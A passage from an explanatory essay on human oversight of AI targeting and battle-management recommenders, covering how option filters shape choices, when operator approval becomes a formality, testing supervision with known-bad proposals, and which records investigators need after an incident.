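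This makes filtering part of the decision. Suppose the software ranks options by how soon a weapon can strike, and the top 18 all use the same fast missile with slightly different launch times. A slower weapon that would put fewer nearby houses at risk ranks 40th. The operator can choose when to launch, but the ranking's designer has in effect already chosen the missile.

A better filter would group similar options and show the best of each group. If the 300 options amount to six different plans, she can spend 30 seconds on each. She also needs a summary of what the filter removed, such as this invented one:

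| Result | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Removed because the weapon is out of range | 90 |
| Removed because the strike would be too late | 60 |
| Ranked too low to show | 132 |
| Shown to the operator | 18 |

The display should also show the ranking criteria and warn the operator when a rule has removed every option of one kind. For example, if it warned that a ten-minute deadline had ruled out all slower weapons, an operator who knew the deadline was flexible could extend it and check the options again. But a summary of discarded options cannot include options that the software never generated.

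Reviewers can check the filter afterwards by examining a random sample of the options it discarded. If they examine 30 of the 282 and find no mistakes, the filter could still have wrongly discarded up to about 9 per cent of the 282, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They would need samples from many problems to find a rare but serious fault.

Colonel Ohlund, who led the sprints, said this level of output lets commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously" (Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Running several at once leaves even less time to review each one unless the commander adds reviewers.

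### When approval becomes a formality

Supporters of human approval argue that an informed operator keeps control because nothing happens until she agrees and she can use knowledge the software lacks. Experiments partly support this view. The Australian students who saw how a recommender reached its advice were right more often than the recommender, and operators who guided the MIT planner found more targets than the one who accepted every schedule.

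Ramos argues from combat that AI lacks the judgment to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He would use AI to combine sensor feeds and point out contradictions, which he says might have changed the outcome in 2009, but would leave the decision to a person.

His own case also shows the limits of this position, because he made the wrong decision even though he was well informed and had the authority to refuse. The Australian students had nothing else to do. Captain Steven Mohan, who took part in the Air Force sprint, told Henley that working with the software could improve performance "without losing operator judgment", but the published account does not include the number of bad recommendations people rejected.

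Critics reply that approval under time pressure can become a formality. Their best experimental evidence comes from the first RoboLeader experiment, where people who saw no reasons for the suggestions accepted more than half of the bad ones, even with no time limit. A busy operator has to decide faster, and NDTV reports that AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations" under the revised targeting doctrine. An operator who approves everything adds no protection against the software's mistakes but may still take the blame for them.

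In the same experiment, people who saw the reason for each suggestion accepted far fewer bad ones, which counters the critics' argument. Quick approvals can also rely on earlier planning. If a commander has spent an hour deciding where vehicles may go and what they must never do, an operator may need only five seconds to approve a patrol within those limits. This becomes risky when events differ from what the commander planned for.

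Approval rates alone cannot show which side is right about a particular station. Suppose a recommender is right 95 per cent of the time and makes 35 proposals an hour. An operator who catches every mistake will approve 95 per cent of the proposals on average, while one who never checks will approve them all. In about one hour in six, the recommender will make no mistakes and both operators will approve every proposal.

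A commander can test an operator's supervision with simulated shifts that include proposals known to be bad. If the operator approves 98 per cent of both the good and the bad proposals, her approval is a formality. The test has to run at the pace of a real mission, because an operator who judges five proposals an hour well may stop checking when she gets 35, and nobody can exercise much judgment over hundreds an hour.

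### What to record for later review

After an accident, investigators need to know what the operator could see and how long she had to act. Directive 3000.09 requires auditable technology but does not list what to save for each decision. The Senate committee's draft would require records of target selection data and logic. Liang reports that the draft would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A Senate bill published by the U.S. Congress includes operators' actions among the required records.

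A narrower requirement took effect on 8 September 2026, under an instruction described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams that use AI to develop software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Investigators can use these records to help trace how developers built a recommender, but not to find out what it recommended on a particular day.

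A useful record of the fence decision might contain the following:

| Record | Example | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Alarm at 14:02, wind report 40 minutes old, software version and weights | Whether the software had the right facts |
| Alternatives | Vehicle 1 scored 0.67; vehicle 3 removed for lack of fuel | Whether the software had a better option |
| Explanation shown | The exact display, and any details the operator opened | What she could have known |
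| Operator's changes | Chose vehicle 1 after 12 seconds, with three other proposals waiting | Whether she had time to judge |
| Outcome | Vehicle 1 arrived at 14:05 and found a broken sensor | What followed from her choice |

The system should save the explanation as it appeared, because regenerating it later may produce a different one. It should also save the discarded options, since 6,000 of them at two kilobytes each take up only 12 megabytes. It should record how many proposals were waiting, too. Without that number, investigators can't tell a hurried approval from a careful one and may blame the operator for a workload that her commanders set.

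Reviewers should judge a single decision by what the operator could have known at the time, because a sensible decision can end badly and a rejected proposal has no outcome. They should use outcomes mainly to look for patterns across many decisions.

The operator's own reasons are the hardest part to record, because only she can supply them. If she made 35 decisions an hour and took ten seconds to explain each one, she would spend almost six minutes of that hour on explanations. Asking for reasons only when she rejects a proposal would save time, but it would also make acceptance easier and encourage her to approve without checking. Asking for reasons in a small random sample of both acceptances and rejections would be better.
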